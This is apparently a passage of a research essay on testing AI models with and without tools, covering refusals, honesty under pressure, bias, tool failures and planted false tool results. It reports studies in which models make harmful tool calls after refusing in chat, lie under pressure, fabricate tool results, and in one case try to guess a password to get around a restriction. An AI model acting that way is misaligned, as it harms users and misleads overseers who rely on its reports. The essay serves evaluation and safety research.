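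A recent base model is also an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of assistant training, because web text now contains many conversations with chatbots and developers may add instruction-style examples to pretraining. The base Llama that Du and colleagues tested already refused 21% of harmful requests. When a base model refuses or writes a plausible tool call, it may have learned to do so from transcripts of other assistants.

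Outsiders can't run the comparison for most frontier models because the developers keep the base versions private. Developers could run the two-by-two test themselves and publish all four scores without releasing any weights.

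## Testing refusals, honesty and bias with and without tools

Refusing requests, staying honest under pressure and favouring one side in politics are dispositions. Factual questions don't test them, so each needs its own comparison with and without tools. Comparing an assistant with its base model can help show that post-training taught it to refuse a request, but not whether it will still refuse once it can search the web or send emails.

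Suppose a user asks how to get into a stranger's email account. The model gives no useful help without tools, but explains a working method when it has a search engine. The search engine may have made the model willing to help, or the model may have been willing all along and the search supplied a method it didn't know. If the model helps both times but quotes a web page the second time, the tool has changed only the text the model draws on.

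An evaluator can separate these cases by sending the same request under four conditions, a shorter version of the set for factual questions:

1. The model has no tool.
2. The prompt describes a tool, but the model never calls it.
3. The tool returns a harmless page on an unrelated subject.
4. The tool returns a relevant page, ideally in one version that contains the answer and one that doesn't.

Each response needs two scores, one for willingness and one for content. The willingness score records whether the response was a refusal on principle, a statement that the model couldn't find or do what the user wanted, or an attempt to help. The content score records whether the answer was correct and how much harm it could do. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) shows why one score isn't enough. DrugAgent, a research agent, refused only 8.7% of harmful requests on average,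 yet harmful requests succeeded only 1.3% of the time, so most of its responses were neither refusals nor useful help.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall as soon as the prompt describes a tool | The tool's presence, or the wording that comes with it, changed the model's willingness |
| Refusals fall after an irrelevant return | Extra text or an extra step weakened refusal |
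| Refusals fall only after a relevant return | The page made the request seem acceptable, or easier to answer |
| Refusals stay level, but answers become more harmful | The tool increased the model's ability |
| "I won't" turns into "I couldn't find it" | The model may now be willing but unable |

### The 2025 studies of retrieval

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The study gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used another model to judge the answers. Adding the documents markedly changed the behavior of eight models, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to about 1%.

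Harmful documents explain little of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with safe ones, so its overall rate was

0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%.

About four in five of its unsafe answers therefore came when the documents were safe. In some, the model turned harmless information into harmful advice, for example by using a page about police GPS trackers to explain how to evade pursuit. In others, it added material from memory despite instructions to use only the documents.

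*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first released as "Safety Devolution in AI Agents") tested five small models that could run their own searches. The table gives refusal rates on SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks. The safety prompt in the last column told the model to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search | Web search with safety prompt |
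|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

Retrieval lowered refusals in every model, but the open web was not consistently worse than Wikipedia. The safety prompt brought the refusal rate nearly back to its original level in two models and had no effect in two others. Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the four open models with their refusal directions removed, and concluded that agents built on ordinary models often behaved less safely than these altered models. That holds for some of their bias tests, but the altered models always refused fewer harmful requests than the agents did.

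With Llama 3.2 3B, one retrieved document caused most of the change. Retrieving ten documents at a time over four rounds of searching, or retrieving more accurately, made little further difference. Yu and colleagues took this to mean that the mere presence of retrieved text changes behaviour. But neither study's main comparison included an unused tool or an irrelevant page, and in both the instructions changed along with the documents. An instruction to answer from the documents might lower refusals by itself.

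### A 2026 test that separates the causes

The models in those studies are now far behind the best available, and later work has narrowed the claim about harmless documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, used 346 harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia. They supplied the documents directly, so the quality of the search engine couldn't affect the result. The table shows how often five open models gave the correct harmful answer:

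| Model | No documents | Unrelated documents | On-topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

These figures measure content. Judges also rated how harmful the responses were, and they rated all five models safest when given unrelated documents, so extra text alone didn't make these models less safe. On-topic documents that lacked the answer made Qwen clearly more harmful and Phi slightly more harmful, but the other three models' harm rates were at or below those with no documents.

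With unrelated documents, many more of the models' refusals cited missing information, so the low rates don't mean that the models had become more principled. Phi-4, for example, was asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents that appears in an extremist book. It called the request inappropriate when it had no documents, but when it had documents on gardening, it replied that they didn't mention the book. A scorer who counted both replies as refusals would miss the change in reason.

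The two sets of results may differ partly because the questions differ. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ask for specific facts, which a model often can't supply if the page lacks them. Many of An and colleagues' questions are general requests that a model can answer from memory if it doesn't refuse. The newer benchmark also omits the best current models, because submitting its questions would break the terms of the commercial services.

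### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Much of the 2026 research has moved from retrieved text to harmful actions. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, come closest to the four-condition design, with an added step for the instructions. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and measured refusals in eight open models:

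| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
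| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Agent instructions alone had little consistent effect, but showing the models the tools lowered refusals in all eight models. The refusal rates of Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b differed by three points in chat and by 50 points when the models were told to act. Part of the gap between chat and tool use may come from the measurement, since a language model judged the chat responses while software checked for harmful tool calls in the conditions with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the gap might be different with it on.

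The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. A direction that separated the two in chat also separated them on the tool prompts, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same reading along this direction, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat, especially when the reading was low.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap request by request. Their main measure is

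divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat).

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, a divergence rate of 52%. The rate of unsafe calls works out to about 62% for the requests it didn't refuse in chat, so a chat refusal was a weak guide to what the model would do with tools. Divergence in the other four models ranged from 10% to 29%.

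Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, but this reflects a reluctance to use tools more than good judgement about when to use them. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On harmless requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Gupta and colleagues changed the prompts' wording as well as the tools, since only the tool prompts named specific tools. Their measure also includes random variation between runs. A model that refuses each request 60% of the time, and otherwise complies, would show a divergence of 40% even if tools made no difference. A second chat run would measure this variation, as it does for factual questions.

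A model can also refuse and act in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found such cases in all six. Even when the instructions stressed safety, models made a forbidden tool call but refused in their final message in 219 runs. In most of the test settings, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. So some of these models may have fetched the records, seen what they were and then declined to share them. That is still a privacy breach, but it's different from refusing a request while carrying it out.

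### What developers report

Anthropic's system cards cover refusals with and without tools, but comparing the results doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the tools. The Claude Opus 4.6 card has separate tests for single harmful requests in chat and for malicious computer use, in which the model operates ordinary software through its screen. In pilot tests of computer use, Anthropic found misuse that was absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, the model entered instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Anthropic concludes in the card, as quoted by The Decoder, that standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical interfaces). Results for Opus 4.5 were similar.

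In Anthropic's tests, as reported by HackerNoon, Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of malicious computer-use tasks, Opus 4.5 refused 88.4% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7%, all without extra safeguards. The difference between these rates and a model's refusal rate in chat would reflect both the effect of the tools and the difference between the tasks.

Later cards show that the two results can change independently. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though adding the safety instructions used on claude.ai made them less frequent. Those instructions also helped Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 refused very few harmless chat requests in sensitive areas and scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety. The outline of Mowshowitz's review shows that the Mythos 5.2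 card still covers harmful chat requests and agent safety in separate chapters. A developer could compare the two directly by running the same requests through both interfaces and publishing the paired results.

### Superficial refusals or sensitivity to context

If a model refuses a request in chat but complies when it has tools, post-training may have taught it to write refusals in conversation without teaching it to avoid the corresponding actions.

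A model should sometimes behave differently with tools than without them, and then neither result is its "true" disposition. A pharmacy's assistant with access to prescription records, for example, should answer questions that a general chatbot might reasonably decline. The pharmacy has presumably authorised the use of the records it connected, so access to them is evidence about who is asking and why.

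To choose between these readings, we can check whether the change in behaviour follows something that makes the request more acceptable. In Rodríguez and colleagues' test it mostly doesn't. The requests stayed harmful, and carrying out a harmful task usually does more damage than describing it, so good judgement would if anything lead to more refusals with tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that process images, found that repeating the original request just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals. If good judgement had caused those refusals to disappear, repeating the request wouldn't have brought them back. The first reading therefore seems more convincing for these results.

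That still doesn't make the result with tools the true one, because it also depends on the prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 27B made unsafe tool calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat when given a neutral prompt, but only 3% when given safety instructions. Evaluators should therefore report a separate refusal rate for each situation instead of an average.

### Honesty after a search

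Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, provide the separate measure of belief that an honesty test needs, using about 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer. The test works as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by having it write a press statement for a company with something to hide. The model's claim is *S*.
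2. In neutral prompts, the evaluator asks about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions check that the answers fit together. The consistent answer is the belief, *B*.
3. If *S* ≠ *B*, the model lied. If *B* differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

A model that believes Perey discovered radium, and says so under pressure, is therefore honest but wrong. If its neutral answers conflict, it has "no belief" and can't count as lying. This rule is sensible, but it favours models with few stable beliefs, so an evaluator should also report the lie rate among only the examples where the model has a belief.

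In the original results, which are now dated, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

Tools complicate step 2. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because these could change the model's belief, but search results often change it too. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of MASK's six categories puts the relevant facts in the prompt and skips the belief questions. Skipping them is risky when the facts come from a web page, because the model may have good reason to doubt the page.

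An evaluator who adds search to MASK therefore needs two belief measurements, *B*₀ before the search and *B*₁ after it, both without pressure. Suppose the tool returns a false page that credits Perey with discovering radium:

| *B*₀ | *B*₁ | *S*, under pressure | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francium | Radium | Radium | The page misinformed the model, which isn't lying |
| Francium | Francium | Radium | The model didn't accept the page, so this is a lie |
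| Francium | Radium | Francium | The claim is true, but contradicts what the model seems to believe after the search |

A comparison with *B*₀ alone would get the first and third rows wrong. Even *B*₁ may show only that the model is repeating the page, and asking three times with the same page in context is a weak check. Indirect questions that the page doesn't answer, such as who discovered element 87, are more informative. MASK also counts only false statements, so it would miss an omission such as Opus 4.5 not mentioning the planted search results.

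### Bias with search on and off

Yu and colleagues also tested bias using BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, for example about age and memory. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, with lower scores for more stereotyped answers. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 4.28 without retrieval to 3.54 with Wikipedia and 3.37 with web search. Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 4.83 to 2.22 with Wikipedia and 2.88 with web search.

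The change in refusals may explain some of this. Gemma refused 96% of the BBQ questions without retrieval and 52% with Wikipedia. If the judge gave refusals high marks, Gemma's score would fall as it answered more questions, even if its views hadn't changed. Scoring only the questions that the model answers under both conditions would help to separate a change in views from a change in refusals.

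Similar tests of one model's political bias with search on and off seem to be rare. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) instead compares search engines with chatbots. It sorts material on US political issues into five categories, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, so an even split would put 20% in each. The moderately Democratic category made up 44% of Bing's results and 34% of ChatGPT's. The comparison suggests that search results can have a political slant of their own, but it doesn't show how search would change ChatGPT's answers. Each chatbot figure is also based on only four or five queries.

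A better test is to ask one model the same political questions without search, with recorded results from each of two engines, and with a deliberately balanced set of pages. If the answers follow each engine's slant, the slant probably comes from the search results. If the model's original slant remains with balanced pages, it more likely comes from training. The evaluator should also save the queries the model writes when it runs its own searches, because a slanted query can return slanted pages from a neutral engine.

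## What models do when a tool fails or is missing

Switching search off before a test shows how a model behaves without search from the start, but in ordinary use, tools more often fail partway through a task. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) classified the steps that search agents took on four benchmarks. On three of them, websites' anti-bot defences blocked 6–8% of the steps. If 7% of steps are blocked and the failures are independent, an agent that takes 20 steps would hit at least one blocked page about three times in four (1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77).

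What the model should do next depends on how the tool failed:

| Situation | Reasonable response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is absent | Answer from memory and say so, or abstain if the answer can't be in memory | Inventing the tool or its result |
| The tool returns an error | Retry, try another route, then answer from memory and mention the error | Repeating the same call, or claiming that it worked |
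| The tool returns nothing | Reword the query, then give the remembered answer as unconfirmed | Dropping a correct answer |
| The tool returns stale data | Give the answer with its date and look for something newer | Presenting old information as current |

Answering from memory only makes sense for facts the model could have learned. It can still answer "francium" without a search engine, but it should abstain when asked for a current share price.

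A tool can return stale data by design. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), once the model has used a connector (a link to a source such as the user's email), OpenAI gives it only cached copies of web pages. This stops an attacker from using live requests to extract private data. But if a cached page has no date, the model could easily present last month's price as today's.

### Dropping a correct answer after an empty search

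*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which Qwen3-8B's searches found nothing and it responded that it had insufficient information, although it could have answered correctly from memory.

An empty search is some evidence against an answer, but often not much. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and a search would find a supporting page 80% of the time if the answer is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. After an empty search, the probability that the answer is right is

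(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

The model should be less sure but still give the answer. For an obscure fact that the search engine would find only 30% of the time, the probability falls only slightly, to 0.88.

It is unclear how often models make this mistake. Direct access to tools lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA from 44.9% to 39.9%, and Qwen3-32B's from 53.5% to 47.0%. Żywot and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's loss to retrieved text overriding correct memories. They don't report how many of the lost answers followed an empty search, and five points is about ten of the 198 questions. When the models reasoned first, Qwen3-32B lost one point, but Qwen3-8B still lost 4.5. Evidence-blocked search caused bigger drops in *LiveBrowseComp*, but those searches still returned misleading pages, so they don't isolate the effect of an empty result either.

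A model that gives up after its first empty search can also miss a correct answer. For one question, Qwen3-8B had to work out who performed "Never Too Loud", find the city where that act started, and name the castle there. Without tools, it answered "Tower of London". With search, it got three empty results, then reworded its query and identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto. It searched again and found the right castle, Casa Loma. In Kale's test, models were less accurate when they searched twice than when they searched once. But models probably search more on harder questions, so this doesn't show that retrying lowers accuracy.

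### Inventing a tool or its result

When a task asked for a line of dialogue from a YouTube video, Qwen3-8B called a nonexistent tool named "video_analysis" 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning switched on, the model found the line in a single web search.

That failure at least leaves the user with no answer. An invented result is more harmful because it looks like a success. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a forum post, describes Qwen3-32B being asked for Apple's current share price with no tools available. The model reasoned that it had a tool called "get_stock_price" and answered "$193.67". The post reports that Qwen3 made false claims of tool use in 16.7% of trials, but with 6 to 14 trials per condition, that could be a single case. Llama 4 Scout had the same rate, yet the post counts the Llama models as having passed. The post is therefore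 very weak evidence of how common the problem is.

ToolBeHonest, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to measure such errors. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, provide more recent rates. They wrote requests for 296 tools, choosing ones that a model couldn't answer from memory, and tested two situations. In one, the model had no tools. In the other, it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A response counted as a hallucination if the model claimed to have the missing tool, used the wrong one, or simply answered. The table compares standard models with versions that reason first:

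| Model | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Wrong tool, standard | Wrong tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

The reasoning versions did worse in every comparison, though some differences were tiny. For Qwen3-8B with no tool, the gap was about four requests out of 296.

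The rates with a wrong tool probably overstate the problem. In that condition, the instructions required the model "to conduct function calling", while the instructions for the model without tools described it only as a helpful assistant. A model that called the calculator may have been following that instruction. The requests also named the missing tool when the model had no tools, but only described the task when it had a wrong one.

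Yin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason and call tools. Its hallucination rate with no tool rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4%, so they conclude that reasoning is the main factor. However, the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's reached only 0.28. More effective training of any kind might have had a similar effect. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also raised the hallucination rate, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

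Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong a conclusion from one small model and two remedies.

Models may also invent results when only some of their calls fail. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects user reports that Claude Opus 4.8 described output that no tool had produced, including after the software had cancelled part of a batch of calls. These reports are anecdotal, but a failure test should include batches in which only some calls fail.

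Longer tasks can make models more likely to fill gaps with invented content. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis* found that Step Deep Research, an agent that writes reports, tended to make up data when it lacked evidence for a required part of the report. GPT-5-mini more often stopped searching too early.

### What developers have measured

OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some tasks, OpenAI had disabled the web browser or other tools, or made them return error codes. OpenAI then measured how often the model's responses were deceptive, meaning they misrepresented its reasoning or actions. With broken browsing tools, the rate was 11%, compared with 61% for the older o3. On questions about an image that OpenAI had removed, the rate was 9%, compared with 87% for o3.

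This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce invented results. But the test closely resembles the training, so the model may do worse with unfamiliar kinds of failure. The deception rate also doesn't measure whether the model still gave correct answers from memory, so a model that always replied "the browser isn't working" would get a perfect score.

Anthropic tested its models on 500 prompts that needed an unavailable tool, such as a database or a way to run code, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of the prompts, compared with 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier models often wrote a fake tool call and its result. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report, gives Opus 4.7 a score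 of 89.5% on what appears to be the same test.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 misrepresents files and tool outputs less than its predecessors do. The finding is based on many kinds of simulated scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the model does this when a tool is broken. Published rates for broken tools seem to be scarce for current models, and OpenAI's figures from August 2025 remain the clearest example.

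Training on impossible tasks can also teach a model to work around restrictions. Some of the computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training showed a login screen but gave the model no password, and the model could earn a reward by guessing one. In a separate test Anthropic built of this situation, all its production models tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the restriction in about 20% of runs. A model that responds this way may do something the user never authorised, even though it doesn't invent a result.

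### Factual errors with browsing on and off

OpenAI also tested GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 on requests for long factual answers, with and without browsing. The table gives the share of factual claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*:

| Test | GPT-5, browsing | GPT-5, no browsing | o3, browsing | o3, no browsing |
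|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| FActScore, biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

Losing the browser increased errors far more for biographies than for general concepts. In biographies with 50 claims each, GPT-5 would make about two errors per biography without the browser, compared with one in every two biographies with it. o3 would make about 12 errors per biography instead of three.

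Losing internet access seems to worsen citations even more. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, although GPT-4o got about twice as many wrong.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying press coverage, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2's reasoning model, and a lower rate when the model can browse. The same coverage gives 16.8% for GPT-5's reasoning model. That is several times higher than any GPT-5 figure in the table, so OpenAI must have measured something different.

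Search can make a very large difference on short questions. In Kale's test on facts from before the models' cutoffs, GPT-5-mini scored 52.3% without search and 84.6% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.4% and 74.7%. Search also made the models overconfident. The average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.27, so the model's confidence isn't a reliable sign of whether a search has worked.

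### Why an average hides the risk

Suppose two systems both score 90% with tools, but System A scores 70% without them and System B only 35%. If the tools are down for a share *d* of questions, the expected score is

(1 − *d*) × score with tools + *d* × score without tools.

If the tools are down 5% of the time, System A's expected score is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89.0%, and System B's is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 35 = 87.25%. These averages differ by only 1.75 points, but the systems' scores during an outage differ by 35 points.

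A test that included outages at this rate would probably not detect the difference. With 1,000 questions per system, the 95% interval for the gap would extend about 2.8 points either side of the estimate. In a separate test with the tools down for every question, 100 questions per system would give an interval of about 13 points either side, which is easily narrow enough to detect a gap of 35 points.

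The average also assumes that outages are unrelated to what people need. A storm, for example, could cut the network just as people start asking urgent questions. If 20% of the urgent questions arrived during outages, the expected scores on them would be 86% and 79%.

How a model behaves when a tool fails matters little to someone who can wait an hour and ask again, but it matters a great deal on a ship or at a remote site with no connection, where only the score without tools is relevant. On a restricted network, such as one that allows only approved websites, the search tool may work but repeatedly return no results.

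Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA. GPT-5's small reasoning model got 22% right, 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The GPT-5 model would be much safer to rely on during a tool outage, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

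### A failure-injection test

An evaluator can measure all this by making the tools fail on purpose:

1. Choose three kinds of question: stable facts that the model reliably answers closed-book, stable facts that it doesn't, and questions that need live data.
2. Put software between the model and its tools that replays recorded, correct results. The questions and the working results then stay the same in every run.
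3. Create a version of the test for each failure. Remove the tool, return an error code, return an empty list, or return an old page. Let some errors clear on the second attempt, to see whether the model retries, and cancel some calls while others succeed.
4. Make 0%, 5%, 25% and 100% of calls fail, and run every question several times at each rate. Decide in advance which calls will fail, so that every system faces the same pattern.
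5. For each run, record whether the answer was correct, whether the model abstained, whether it told the user about the failure, and whether it reported a result that isn't in the log. Record any attempts to get around a restriction too.
6. Repeat the test with an added instruction to answer from memory, and say so, when a tool fails.

If each tool call has a 5% chance of failing, an agent that makes ten calls has a 40% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Because the chance of a failure depends on the number of calls, the evaluator should calculate disclosure and invention rates only from runs in which a call failed. The runs with no failures show whether a model that discloses real failures also reports failures that didn't happen.

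It also helps to calculate how many of its closed-book answers the model still gives when the tool fails. Suppose System A knows 70% of the answers but abandons half of them whenever a search comes back empty, while System B knows 35% and keeps them all. Both would score 35% during the outage. An instruction or further training might recover the answers that System A drops, but System B would need a better model or an offline library.

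## What models do when tool results are false or hostile

When a tool breaks, an error code or an empty list usually shows that something has gone wrong. A false result gives no such sign, so the model can judge it only by its content and what the model already knows.

Researchers study this by planting false results to create a knowledge conflict, in which a tool return contradicts the model's closed-book answer. They then calculate two rates:

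adoption rate = (runs in which the final answer repeats the false content) / (runs in which the false content reached the model)

override rate = the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool

If a model's training data doesn't include the winner of a recent election, the model has little basis for rejecting a search engine's answer, so a high adoption rate can be reasonable. The override rate is more worrying because it covers cases in which the model could have answered correctly without the tool.

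### Planting false results in three tools

Yang and colleagues measured both rates in 14 models, most of them the smaller or cheaper members of their families. In the web search test, a language model rewrote real search results to support a wrong answer. The wrong answer was plausible (such as a former chancellor of Germany), invented, or taken from an unrelated question. In the sub-agent test, a second model supplied summaries of documents, and the experimenters either replaced one main claim with a false one or added a false claim.

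The third tool ran Python code for arithmetic problems. The experimenters changed every number *o* in its output to

*o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r* or *o*′ = *s* × *o* / *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100.

Here *p* sets the size of the error and *s* is either 1 or −1, so half the problems also had the wrong sign. If a program prints 491 and *p* is 10, the model sees 540.1, 446.4, or one of those numbers with its sign reversed. The table gives averages over the 14 models:

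| Tool | False content | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Smaller error (*p* from 1 to 100) | 35.5% | 33.5% |
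| Code | Larger error (*p* from 101 to 10,000) | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The 35.5% for smaller code errors is an average of two figures. Models repeated 56.3% of the false numbers that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

Knowing the answer doesn't seem to be enough to keep a model from repeating a tool's errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano both solved about 94% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, but Gemini repeated 8.3% of the smaller errors and GPT-5.4 nano repeated 60.4%, so the difference seems to come from disposition rather than knowledge. Reasoning before answering helped somewhat, lowering the largest Qwen model's override rate from 66.4% to 44.1% for search and from 34.0% to 17.0% for code.

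Plausible errors in search results overrode models' correct knowledge about as often for facts that never change (53.9%) as for facts that change fast (56.1%). For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after a corrupted search.

The search test was harsher than most real searches. Every corrupted return that counted contained the planted answer, and the experimenters removed the correct answer wherever they detected it, so searching again brought back more false results. This resembles a compromised search provider more than a web with a few bad pages. The corruption in the code test was easier to detect because the tool multiplied every number by the same factor, so a model that asked it to print 2 would have got a different number.

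### The frontier models

Yang and colleagues also gave four stronger models the plausible search errors, on 90 of the questions:

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Planted answer reached the model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 100% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

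These models gave up fewer correct answers than most of the 14, but still gave up more than a third. The override rates are too uncertain to rank the models. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Each closed-book answer came from a single attempt, so some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses.

The adoption rate doesn't measure how often the false content reaches a model. Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate, but the planted answer reached it on only 60% of the questions, so it repeated the falsehood on about 36% of all 90. Grok 4.6 had the lowest adoption rate but repeated the falsehood on about 49% of all questions. An evaluator comparing whole systems should report both the adoption rate and the share of all questions on which the model repeated the falsehood.

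In tests closer to ordinary work, a false reading report about a long document had the largest effect. When seven models answered four-option questions from the report, the adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate probably exaggerates how much knowledge the models gave up, because they averaged only 40.3% without the report and some lucky guesses will have passed the two-of-three rule for a known answer. When tasks combined a corrupted fact with a corrupted calculation, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

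### When deferring is rational

A model that abandons a correct answer may still be reasoning well, given what it could know. Suppose it gives its own answer A a probability of 0.90 and another answer B a probability of 0.02. It then consults a tool that is right 95% of the time, and the tool returns B.

How far it should move depends on how the tool goes wrong. Let *k* be the chance that the tool names B when A is true and the tool is mistaken. Bayes' rule gives the two answers these weights:

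B: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

A: 0.90 × 0.05 × *k* = 0.045*k*

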